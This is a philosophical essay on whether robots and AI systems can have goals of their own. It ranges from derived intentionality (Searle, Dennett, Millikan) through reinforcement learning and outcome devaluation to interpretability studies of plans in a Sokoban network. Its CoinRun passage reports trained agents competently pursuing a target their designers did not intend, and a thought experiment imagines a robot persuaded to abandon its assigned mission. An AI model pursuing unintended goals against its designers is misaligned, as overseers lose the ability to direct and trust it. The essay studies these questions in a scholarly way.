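People didn't choose to feel hunger or to fear falling. Natural selection gave them those tendencies. Anyone who thinks that a robot's goal is really the engineer's, because it came from outside the robot, has to explain how a goal that came from natural selection can be a person's own.

Philosophers have mostly argued about this in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. The argument applies to goals because the planning collector's goal is an entry about cans and a bin. If the entry is about cans only because an engineer treats it that way, the goal is hardly the robot's own.

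### Derived and original intentionality

Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing gets from its makers or users, and original intentionality is aboutness that it has without them. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a printed sentence about Napoleon. The ink marks are about him because people with beliefs about Napoleon use such sentences to communicate. On the usual view, those people's beliefs are about Napoleon even if nobody interprets them.

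An encyclopedia has derived intentionality too. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. Suppose somebody puts the text into a computer and turns the index into a program that answers typed questions. The program is still a tool, even if a naive user might think she was talking to someone who knew the answers. The same seems true of a chess computer, even though some of its states represent positions on the board and it has the goal of beating its opponent. Dennett and Haugeland say examples like these have convinced many people that no artefact could have original intentionality, but they don't think the examples amount to an argument.

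In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) starts his argument with how people talk about simple machines, such as when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He thinks people say this because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". The door serves our purposes, so we describe it as if it had purposes. Searle says that he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and that an adding machine understands nothing.

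Searle argues that a clever program wouldn't change this. He imagines a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules written in English. Some critics reply that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work out the answers in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

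Searle claims that running a program is never enough by itself to produce original intentionality, but he doesn't conclude that having a maker rules it out. He holds that certain brain processes produce intentionality, and that a machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could think. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he treats the meaning of language as derived from the intrinsic, biologically more basic intentionality of the mind or brain. So for Searle, the planning collector lacks original intentionality because it has only a program, and it would still lack it if the program had come about by accident.

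An encyclopedia entry about cans has no effects until somebody reads it, whereas the planning collector uses its entry "can in bin" to work out where to drive, even if nobody ever reads that entry. Searle can reply that the robot uses only the entry's shape, as the man in the Chinese room uses only the shapes of the symbols. But we can no longer say that the robot's entry is about cans only because of what its readers do with it.

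### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett thinks the distinction between derived and original intentionality fails on close examination. He begins with a soft-drink machine containing a device that accepts American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state we can call Q. Inserting a worthless metal disc sometimes does the same, and we call that a mistake. But Dennett and Haugeland point out that, under the laws of physics, certain discs produce Q just as reliably as quarters do. The device counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and discs, only because of the purposes of the people who build, own and use it.

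Suppose somebody moves the device to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same stock as American quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell them apart. The device is unchanged inside and goes into the same physical state as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake.

Dennett asks what the device's state means when the first Panamanian coin goes in. He doesn't think it matters if a counter on the device still shows more than 1.4 million coins from its years in the United States. If the owner of the local soft-drink franchise picked the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, then it correctly detects one on its first day. If it arrived in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though its states will mean something as soon as somebody sees that it is useful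 and puts it to work.

Herbert could make a similar move if a hospital bought the robot to collect plastic beakers the same width as a soda can. Closing on a beaker was a mistake in the laboratory, but in the hospital the mistake would be closing on a can.

Most of Dennett's opponents accept all this, because they think a coin detector's states don't really mean anything. They disagree with him about people. Suppose somebody takes a man called Jones to another planet, where he sees an animal that looks like a horse but belongs to a different species. Dennett's opponents think Jones either mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or has a new, correct belief about the other species, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no answer, just as there may be none for a coin detector in its first hours abroad.

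### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett next imagines a far more capable machine. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation, even in a good location, couldn't move if somebody decided to put a road through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

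You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have built robots for the same purpose, and yours will have to compete with those robots for fuel and decide when to cooperate. It will need to monitor its own states, and it may be able to report what it takes them to mean. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may lead to century-long projects you never imagined. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you and serve some other cause.

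If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot merely behaves as if it were deciding and planning, because it exists to keep the sleeper alive. Dennett points out that people are in much the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built to carry genes into the future. Like the sleeper, genes can't look after themselves, and the machines that carry them have developed interests of their own, as when people use contraception. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to preserve the sleeper, then ours are too, because we exist to preserve our genes.

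Dennett accepts that genes can't think and that natural selection has no foresight, but he doesn't think this damages the parallel. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for it to do so, since the other chicks would compete with it for food. The cuckoo doesn't understand this reason, and natural selection never represented it, but selection preserved the cuckoos that behaved this way. Dennett concludes that our intentionality is real even though it ultimately derives from a process that represents nothing, and that a robot's could be real in the same way.

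Dennett's second conclusion, which many philosophers find harder to accept, is that when two accounts of a function are equally good, no further fact decides between them. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. We can say that the frog's eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that it correctly signalled a small dark moving thing and the error came later. To choose between these descriptions, we have to ask what the signal is for, and there are no plans to consult because the frog's eye evolved by natural selection. Dennett thinks the same is true of what our thoughts mean.

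### Where Dennett's opponents disagree

Dennett's argument depends on the claim that the robot's goals are derived because somebody built it to serve the sleeper. Searle would agree that the goals are derived, but not for this reason. In his view, whether a thing has original intentionality depends on what its parts can produce now. Natural selection may have built the brain, but the brain produces intentionality by its own causal powers, which the robot's program doesn't do, whoever wrote it. Dennett's parallel between evolution and a designer therefore doesn't refute Searle's position, although Searle still has to say which powers of the brain matter.

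Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, denied that natural selection settles what our thoughts mean. He proposed that meaning comes from how some causal links depend on others. A cow on a dark night may make you think "horse", but only because that thought is already linked to horses. Horses would make you think it whether or not cows ever did. Dennett replies that this doesn't show that the thought means "horse" rather than "horse or anything that looks like one". If it means the latter, you made no mistake about the cow. He thinks Fodor must either claim to know the answer by introspection or go back to asking what the thought is for.

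Dretske thought a robot's goals need not always derive from its designers. He told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning. He also denied that natural selection gives people their reasons, because he counted inherited responses as reflexes. Dennett objected that if trial and error during one life can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

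Tyler Burge accepts that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings, as Dennett says of the coin detector. He rejects Dennett's second conclusion because he assumes that there is always a fact about what a thought means. Saul Kripke is sympathetic to a similar view. He says that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but he finds it bizarre to suppose that a person lacks direct access to whether she means addition by "plus".

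Dennett's argument is strong against anyone who thinks that a goal can't be a robot's own simply because it came from somewhere else. But "derived" can mean that something came from a source or that it still depends on that source. An encyclopedia's meaning is derived in both senses, since it came from people and without readers the book would be paper and ink. A person's thoughts may have come from natural selection without still depending on it. The robot seems closer to the person. If the sleeper died in the robot's fiftieth year and the robot didn't detect it, the robot would go on using its map to find fuel, and the map would still be right or wrong about where the fuel is.

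### Millikan on the functions of artefacts

The philosopher Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that selection can give both organisms and artefacts their functions, but she gives history a larger role than he does. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's proper function by what explains its existence. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is what a heart is for. A malformed heart that has never pumped blood still has this function, so its inability to pump is a malfunction.

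A new kind of machine has no ancestors, so its function has to come from somewhere else. Millikan compares this to a chameleon's skin. The mechanism that changes the skin's colour has the function of matching the background. If a chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has sat on before, its skin gets the function of matching that pattern, and this new function derives from the mechanism's function. Similarly, an engineer's intention has the function of bringing about what she intends, and the thing she makes gets its function from that intention. The capacity to form intentions is a product of evolution and learning.

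On this account, Connell's intention gave Herbert the function of collecting cans, and that function is as real as a heart's. If the finger motor burns out, Herbert malfunctions, whether or not anybody notices. When the hand closes on a visitor's wrist, Herbert's parts all work, but a condition the design relied on is missing. Millikan can draw the same distinction in organisms, where a healthy lung, for example, fails to supply oxygen under water.

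Dennett gives an object's history less weight than Millikan does. He imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. For Millikan, it is a watch that doesn't work. Dennett thinks we can call it that, but that what the object does well may be a better guide to what it is for.

Millikan's account answers the complaint that an artefact's function is only a manner of speaking. But it doesn't show that a robot has goals of its own, because a thing can have a function without having a goal, as a hammer has the function of driving nails but doesn't want anything. The planning collector is a better candidate for having a goal, since its entry "can in bin" has the function of guiding the robot until the can is in the bin. Someone could accept all this and still say it makes no difference to the robot whether the can gets there.

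### Living things and what matters to them

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas objected to Rosenblueth and colleagues' claim that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. He thought they had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose and loses nothing by missing. A living thing must keep taking in matter and energy to exist, so it has needs, and Jonas thought these needs make it more than a device that corrects its own errors.

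Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They look for an organism's goals in how it works now, and reject Dennett's assumption that it gets them from its evolutionary past. The liver and lungs can keep going only if the heart pumps blood, and the heart depends on them too. Pumping is the heart's function because the rest of the body relies on it, and the body's current condition also determines how fast the heart ought to beat. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function as soon as he existed, which Millikan would have to deny.

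They extend the account from organs to behaviour. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that support it, so the habit maintains itself, somewhat as a river deepens the bed that channels it. Barandiaran and Rama think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. Only a large web of habits that support one another makes up an identity, and new behaviour can then be good or bad for the whole web. This helps explain goals that don't serve survival. A hunger striker's goal damages her body, but it may fit everything else she does.

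They also say that in goal-directed behaviour, the goal must shape the behaviour from the start, and the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and find another way round an obstacle. Once the behaviour ends, success or failure must affect what comes next. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She tries the refrigerator, the pantry and a shop before she finds the drink in a café, then goes back for the glass. If the café had had none, she might have tried again, settled for something else or gone home annoyed.

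Herbert fails this test whenever it gets stuck in one of its endless loops. The planning collector does much better, because it can drive round a crate and pick up the next can after delivering the first. But Barandiaran and Rama say that when a robot stops after completing a task, it may only have followed instructions to a point that an observer calls success, and the outcome does not matter to the robot. They would say the same of a robot that records a failure and then halts. On their view, the planning collector lacks an identity that failure could put at risk.

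Organisms sometimes respond to a sign of what matters to them rather than to the thing itself. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, describe how the platelets that start blood clotting respond to a short sequence of amino acids that reliably accompanies an injury. Herbert's hand likewise responds to a broken light beam rather than to a can. Both can go wrong when the sign appears without the thing it normally accompanies. So if clotting has a goal in a sense that Herbert's grip doesn't, the reason can't be how each detects its target. A defender of Jonas would point out that the platelets belong to a body that may die if they fail.

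### Popa on human goals

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that organisms and machines differ in who sets their goals. Popa allows that some AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, which requires only that a system is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself according to some goal or norm. But in Popa's view, the goal belongs to the system's designers. Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody described to it and decide by itself to recommend a helpline, but it still serves the designers' goal of getting people to seek help. Any goals that such a system sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones that people gave it.

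Popa rejects Dennett's claim that the difference between an engineer and natural selection doesn't matter. A butterfly's colouring looks as if somebody designed it to deceive predators, but nobody did. Popa says that an AI system, by contrast, literally is designed. That is correct, but it is not clear why being designed should make the system's goal less its own. If an animal's goal can be its own when nothing intended the animal to have it, we need a further reason to think that a system's goal is less its own because somebody intended the system to have it.

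Popa's reason is that if we describe an AI system without mentioning the human goals behind it, we may conclude that nobody is to blame when it does harm. This is a good reason to mention the designers' goals. But designers can be responsible for what a machine does whether or not the machine also has goals of its own, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible when the dog bites someone for reasons of its own.

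### A robot that recharges and repairs itself

Suppose an engineer gives the planning collector a charging dock and a drawer of spare fingers. The robot drives to the dock when its battery is low and replaces a finger when a test grip fails. If it fails at either task, it will eventually stop working, so failure now seems to have consequences for the robot itself.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) follows Aristotle in holding that natural things have the source of their characteristic changes within them, while an artefact's organisation comes from outside. An oak tree feeds itself and reproduces by nature. A wooden bed can burn, but it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. When people impose a long-term end on a machine, the machine usually has to stay in working order to achieve it. On this view, the planning collector recharges to serve an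 end people imposed on it, since it can't deliver cans with a flat battery.

If we delete the goal "can in bin" and the robot then stands still until its battery runs out, it was recharging only so that it could deliver cans. An engineer could instead build the robot with one permanent goal, to keep itself running. It would then collect cans only because the office staff switch on the charging dock in return.

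Popa would say that the engineer set this goal too. On the same grounds, Popa argues that even artificial organisms that could reproduce would be serving the scientists who made them. The scientists might have added reproduction because it was cheaper than building each generation. This argument is hard to use against Dennett, who can say that natural selection explains why an animal has offspring in a similar way.

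Barandiaran and Rama have a better reply, because it doesn't rely on who set the goal. A robot with a flat battery can sit on a shelf for a year, then be charged and carry on where it left off. Its metal and chips last whether or not it is running. Most animals can't stop and restart like that, because their activity keeps their parts in existence.

Engineers could make the difference smaller by storing the robot's goals and map in memory that needs constant power, and by making the connections behind each routine fade unless the robot keeps using them. If this robot ran out of power, nothing would be left to restart. It isn't clear that Barandiaran and Rama could exclude it, since they locate an agent's identity in its habits, although they think those habits rest on a living body. Some animals can also stop and restart. A tardigrade can dry out, almost stop metabolising, and revive years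 later when it gets wet, and nobody thinks this makes food matter less to it.

Self-maintenance may also be too easy to achieve. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air, but nothing matters to it. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish simple self-sustaining processes, such as whirlpools, from organisms, which produce their own parts and mark themselves off from their surroundings. This excludes the flame, but one can still ask why anything should matter to a thing that produces its own parts but feels nothing. If mattering requires feeling, the question is whether a robot can feel, and self-maintenance is at most a clue that it can. If mattering doesn't require feeling, the robot with fading connections seems to have about as good a claim to goals of its own as a bacterium does.

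### A person with a goal from her parents

Suppose two bakers have a daughter because they want somebody to take over the shop. They bring her to work every morning and praise her bread, and by the age of twenty she wants above all to run the bakery. Her parents chose this goal for her as deliberately as an engineer chooses a goal for a robot. But most people would say that running the bakery is her own goal, and not just something her parents are using her to achieve.

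So a goal can be someone's own even if somebody else intended her to have it, which counts against any argument that relies only on where a robot's goal came from. Popa could reply that adults can set goals for themselves, and that at some point the daughter took up her parents' goal when she could have dropped it. That difference does seem to matter to people, because we would be less sure the goal was hers if her parents had raised her so strictly that she couldn't seriously consider any other life.

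The planning collector can't consider anything else either. It pursues "can in bin" until an engineer changes the entry. The robot that guards the sleeper is different, because another robot can talk it out of its mission. Even if it could be persuaded only by appeal to something else it already cared about, which its designer also supplied, the daughter is in a similar position. If she gives up the bakery to travel, her wish to travel came from somewhere too, and she never chose all her goals from scratch.

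Another difference from the planning collector is that her goal is connected with much of the rest of her life, including her skills, her friends in the shop and when she gets up. If she gave it up, much else would have to change, and she might regret it for years. An engineer can replace "can in bin" with "cup in sink" in a few seconds, and nothing else in the robot has to adjust. On Barandiaran and Rama's view, these connections are a large part of what makes the bakery her own goal. This is a matter of degree, though, and depends on how the robot is organised, not on who organised it. Her parents also couldn't write the goal into her directly, as an engineer can with the planning collector. They could only arrange what happened to her, and she came to want the bakery through years of working in it.

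## What changes when the robot learns its behaviour?

An engineer can write a goal directly into the planning collector, whereas the bakers could only arrange what happened to their daughter. The learning collector is between these two cases. Its designer has given it only a reward, which is a score of 1 for each can it puts in the bin, and a procedure for adjusting its behaviour in response. At first it moves more or less at random.

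### Learning from reward

Engineers call this reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is that the reward comes late. The robot gets no reward for closing its hand at the desk, and by the time the can reaches the bin, the robot has done many other things, most of which didn't help.

One common method, Q-learning, deals with this by keeping a running estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will eventually follow if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the robot adjusts the estimate:

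$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the reward the robot has just received, $s'$ is its current situation, and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The number $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves each time.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 0. To keep the sums short, suppose also that when something breaks the beam, the robot can either close its hand or drive on, and that once it holds a can, it can only take it to the bin.

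With the first can, the robot happens to close its hand. It gets no reward, and the estimate for delivering is still 0, so the estimate for closing stays at 0. Then it delivers the can and gets a reward of 1, which raises the estimate for delivering to 0.5. With the second can, closing the hand again brings no reward, but it now leads to a situation where the estimate for delivering is 0.5. The estimate for closing therefore rises by 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5), to 0.225, and the estimate for delivering rises to 0.75. After the third can, the estimate for closing is 0.45. Over many cans, the estimate for delivering approaches 1 and the estimate for closing approaches 0.9. The estimate for driving on stays at 0, so the robot now closes its hand whenever something breaks the beam, apart from an occasional random trial.

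### What the designer chose

The designer chose the reward, the sensors, the possible movements and the rule for updating estimates, but not the connection between the beam and the hand.

Suppose she had received the mislabelled sensor that Connell would have left out of Herbert's hand, and had plugged it in along with a dozen others. The robot would still have learned to grip when the sensor gave a signal, because gripping at those moments had led to cans in the bin. If she had also reversed the wires to the finger motor by mistake, the robot would have learned to send the "open" command instead. She would not have needed to discover either mistake. On Dretske's theory, this puts the robot in the same category as the rat, not Herbert.

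The designer's reasons still explain why training rewards the robot for delivering cans. If she had rewarded it for each can it lifted instead, it might have spent the morning lifting and dropping the same one. But the robot's own encounters during training explain which of its internal states came to drive which movements.

### Butlin on which learners are agents

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022), Patrick Butlin asks which trained systems meet Dretske's conditions. Roughly, these require that an inner state came to drive an output through learning, and that it did so partly because of what the state indicates.

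The learning collector meets Dretske's conditions, but so does AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its makers trained it by supervised learning, supplying the correct answer for every example while the training procedure adjusted the network to make that answer more likely. Some pattern of activity in the trained network occurs when a photograph shows a panda, and this pattern produces the output "panda" because it occurred with pandas during training. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, so Butlin thinks the conditions are too weak.

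The learning collector's movements affect what it meets next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Nobody gives the collector the correct movement. It gets only a reward, often zero, and has to learn how to reach situations that offer more reward. Closing the hand acquired a value of 0.9 only because of the situation it led to. Butlin calls this instrumental value. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.

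On this definition, the learning collector becomes an agent gradually. It remains one even if an engineer later switches off its learning, because what it learned still explains what it does. Suppose the engineer records its movements in every situation and trains a second network to reproduce them. A robot controlled by that network would behave just like the first, but Butlin says it would not be an agent, because where its movements led had no effect on its training. He accepts the awkward consequence that Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first either.

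Butlin's verdict on planners is harder to accept. He says that using a programmer-supplied model to find the best course of action isn't enough for agency, because it involves no learning. This excludes the planning collector, even though it picks every step because of where that step leads. But if we let the robot mark a door as locked after finding it shut, its route depends partly on learning about the effects of its own movements, so it seems to meet the definition. That is a very small change to turn a non-agent into an agent. Butlin could reply that the robot is only slightly an agent, since he allows agency to come gradually.

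Butlin also uses the definition to explain goals. On his account, a system as a whole has a goal when it produces its outputs because of how they contribute to reward over a stretch of interaction. He warns that this is different from a person having a goal in mind, and from what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. The warning matters here because the learning collector's estimates are just numbers attached to actions in situations, and nothing in them represents a can in the bin.

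### Is training design by other means?

A sceptic may say that an engineer who trains a robot is still designing it, but with a computer doing the tedious part. Fourie agrees, holding that people impose ends on AI systems through training and deployment as well as design.

Dennett had already challenged Dretske to explain why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Butlin answers that without a learning requirement, we would have to count thermostats as agents, along with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits this answer is unsatisfying. He adds that a learner has some independence from what its designers knew, and the mislabelled sensor is an example.

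The sceptic could reply that the engineer doesn't need to know the details, because she could train a hundred robots and sell only the one that behaves as she wants. But her choice wouldn't explain why that robot behaves as it does. If a firm hires only people who speak Portuguese, its policy explains why everybody in the office speaks it, but not why Marta does, since she learned it as a child in Porto. Similarly, the engineer's choice explains why customers get a robot that grips cans, but we have to look at the robot's training to explain why its beam came to drive its hand.

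van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give individual history an even larger role. They hold that what an agent does must relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A single-celled organism's reaction to light doesn't qualify, because it seems to depend entirely on the kind of organism it is. But they also hold that things must be up to an agent. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned to do so from data, yet it isn't up to AlphaFold whether to predict protein shapes at all.

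The sceptic is partly right. The learning collector's history determines how it collects cans, but the designer decided that collecting cans would be rewarded. So learning gives the robot mechanisms that nobody designed. This is a good answer to the claim that every connection in a robot expresses an engineer's belief, but it does not yet answer the claim that the robot's goal is the engineer's. To address that second claim, we first need to know whether the robot has learned a goal or only a set of habits.

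### Rats that no longer want the food

On the first morning after her firm moves, a woman may walk to the old office out of habit. When she first learned the route, she had a reason for going there.

Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions in animals with an experiment called outcome devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a standard version. Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with no lever pressing involved, the experimenters give them pellets together with an injection that makes them sick, so they come to dislike the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days. Finally, both groups can press the lever again, but no pellets come out.

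The experimenters withhold the pellets because, if pressing still produced them, a rat could learn during the test that pressing leads to something nasty, and we couldn't tell whether it had already worked this out. Without pellets, a rat that presses less must be drawing on two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. Bouton counts this as goal-directed action, whereas a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing even though it would refuse to eat the pellet.

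Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting animals have as much of it as they want. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice worked for one flavour of liquid food. They then had 45 minutes with that flavour before one test and 45 minutes with a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after having plenty of the flavour they had worked for than after having the other one.

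Longer training tends to produce habits, but the number of repetitions isn't the only factor. In some experiments, about 360 pairings of a press with a pellet are enough. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, with pellets available in about half of the tones. After about 1,054 pairings, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets, so pressing had not become a habit. It did become a habit in other rats that could earn a pellet in every tone, even when the researchers controlled for the total number of pairings. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also reports that habits can give way to goal-directed action again, for example when the animal moves to a new setting or gets an unexpected reward.

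### The same test for robots

Suppose we train the learning collector until its estimates are 1 for delivering a can and 0.9 for closing its hand. The engineer then drops cans into the bin herself while the robot stands next to it, and gives the robot a score of −1 each time. The robot's actions didn't cause these scores, so its estimates for those actions don't change. When the robot returns to the desk, its estimate for closing its hand is still 0.9, so it closes its hand on the next can. The robot has failed the test, so by the psychologists' standard it collects cans out of habit.

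If the robot's own deliveries also start to earn −1, it will eventually stop, but the estimates for earlier actions fall only one step at a time. After the first unwanted can, the estimate for delivering has dropped from 1 to 0, while the estimate for closing the hand is still 0.9. It takes three unwanted cans before closing the hand is rated no better than driving on. By then the robot has had new training, and the test is about what it does before that.

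Researchers call this kind of learner "model-free". A model-based learner also records which situation each action leads to and how much reward each situation brings, and uses these records to look ahead. Butlin describes one such method, R-Max, which keeps the two kinds of record in separate tables and searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. If the learning collector used R-Max, the engineer's demonstration at the bin would change the reward table's entry for a can in the bin. Back at the desk, the robot would calculate that closing its hand leads to holding a can and then to a can in the bin, which now brings a reward of −1, so it would drive on without gripping even one unwanted can.

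Passing the test doesn't prove that a robot looks ahead in this way. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that another kind of learner can pass the simpler versions. For each situation, this learner stores which later situations usually follow, but not the steps in between. It might store the prediction that holding a can at the desk usually leads to a can in the bin. If cans in the bin become worthless, it can combine this prediction with the new value and stop taking them there. To tell it apart from R-Max, we would have to change where an action leads. For example, we could swap the bin and the sink and let the robot discover this on a few trips that begin halfway down the corridor. Back at the desk, R-Max could work out that its usual route now ends at the sink, while the other learner would still have its old prediction stored for the desk.

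Devaluation is therefore evidence that a robot contains a representation of an outcome and its current value. It is also some evidence that what the representation stands for helps explain the behaviour, because we can use it to predict when the robot will stop. But it is not evidence either way about whether the goal is the robot's own. The planning collector would also stop collecting cans if somebody deleted "can in bin", and its goal is clearly the engineer's.

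The test also shows that a robot can learn from its own experience without acquiring a goal in this sense. The model-free collector meets both Dretske's conditions and Butlin's, but it doesn't represent the outcome its training rewarded.

### A target that the designers did not intend

Training can also produce behaviour aimed at something other than what the designers wanted. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agents ran past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. As Fourie says, such a system competently pursues something other than the training reward, rather than simply failing or acting at random.

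While the coin was at the end of the level, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so training couldn't favour one over the other. Stich raised much the same problem about the rat's inner state. We also can't tell from this result alone whether the agents represented the end of the level or had only learned to keep running right. Testing them on a level that ends on the left could tell us more.

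CoinRun bears on whether a trained system has a goal of its own. If the agents had a target, their designers didn't intend it, so we can't explain it as the agents carrying out their designers' wishes. But an unintended target isn't necessarily the agents' own. A clock with a faulty spring gains ten minutes a day, which nobody intended, but gaining time isn't the clock's goal.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

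We wrote the learning collector's estimates in a table, so we can read them. Modern systems store what they learn in networks with thousands or billions of unlabelled, adjustable numbers. Since 2025, researchers have had some success in finding plans inside such networks and editing those plans to change the behaviour.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network learned by a model-free method over 250 million moves, without a built-in planner.

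Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would keep track of the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these directions from the network's internal activity. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

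The researchers then edited the network's plans. They built 25 levels in which the player could take a short or long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or long route, then rotated and reflected these to make 200 of each type. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers added the activity pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they had edited. Random patterns of a similar size did this in about 30 per cent. The edits to box routes worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

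Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network's activity is divided into channels, each covering the whole grid. In some channels, high activity at a square means that the player will push a box on that square in a particular direction. The network's connections extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so a different route can form.

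To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 route-carrying channels from storing information between steps. The network's success rate fell by about 58 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The connections also encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game, even though its training method is called "model-free". We therefore can't assume that every robot trained like the learning collector will have only habits.

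The routes are good examples of representations because they stand for future moves, can be wrong about them, and guide what the player does. The editing experiments are the best evidence so far that what a representation stands for helps explain behaviour. The researchers chose which patterns to add based on what the patterns stood for, and the player usually did what a player with that plan would do. Even if the added patterns worked only through their physical effects, the researchers could not have known which ones to add without knowing what the patterns stood for.

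However, Bush and colleagues changed the route, not the goal. In every trial they counted as a success, the boxes still ended up on the targets. An engineer can make the planning collector collect cups instead of cans by rewriting one entry. An equivalent edit to the network would make it plan how to push boxes into a corner of our choosing and then push them there. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mostly represent where the targets are, and editing those might send the boxes elsewhere. But the edit might only make the network misrepresent where the targets are while it still pursued the same goal.

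Outcome devaluation is no easier to apply. The network Bush and colleagues studied receives only the board as input, so there is no obvious way to signal that boxes on targets have become worthless. It can change its plan when a route is blocked, but no one has shown that it can similarly give up the goal. In that respect, its pursuit of the targets resembles a habit, even though it plans how to get the boxes there.

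### Goals in language-model agents

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. In 2022, Butlin argued that a model with only this training isn't an agent, because nothing it produces during training affects what it receives next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time were not yet agents. Developers now often add reinforcement learning. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe training in which a model takes many steps in a software environment and the outcome of the whole episode determines its reward. Such training can reinforce an early step because of what it makes possible later, so it seems to meet Butlin's condition.

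When we ask a language model to do something, the goal doesn't necessarily come from its training. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states that depend on the text the model is currently reading from states stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Starting a new conversation removes only the first kind. They also distinguish three ways of producing a state. We can describe it to the model, let it arise from the consequences of the model's own actions, or edit the model's internals. The learning collector got its habits from consequences, while a language model told to reach a certain square got its goal from a description.

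Two states with different origins can differ even when they produce the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a picture of a face. Some people got a shock after seeing it, some watched another person get the shock, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed fear when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, those who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

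A goal that a model gets from its instructions is much like the planning collector's dial. If the user changes the instructions, the model will normally pursue something else. We can test whether the model represents such a goal and uses that representation, but we would learn little from this about whether it has any goal of its own.

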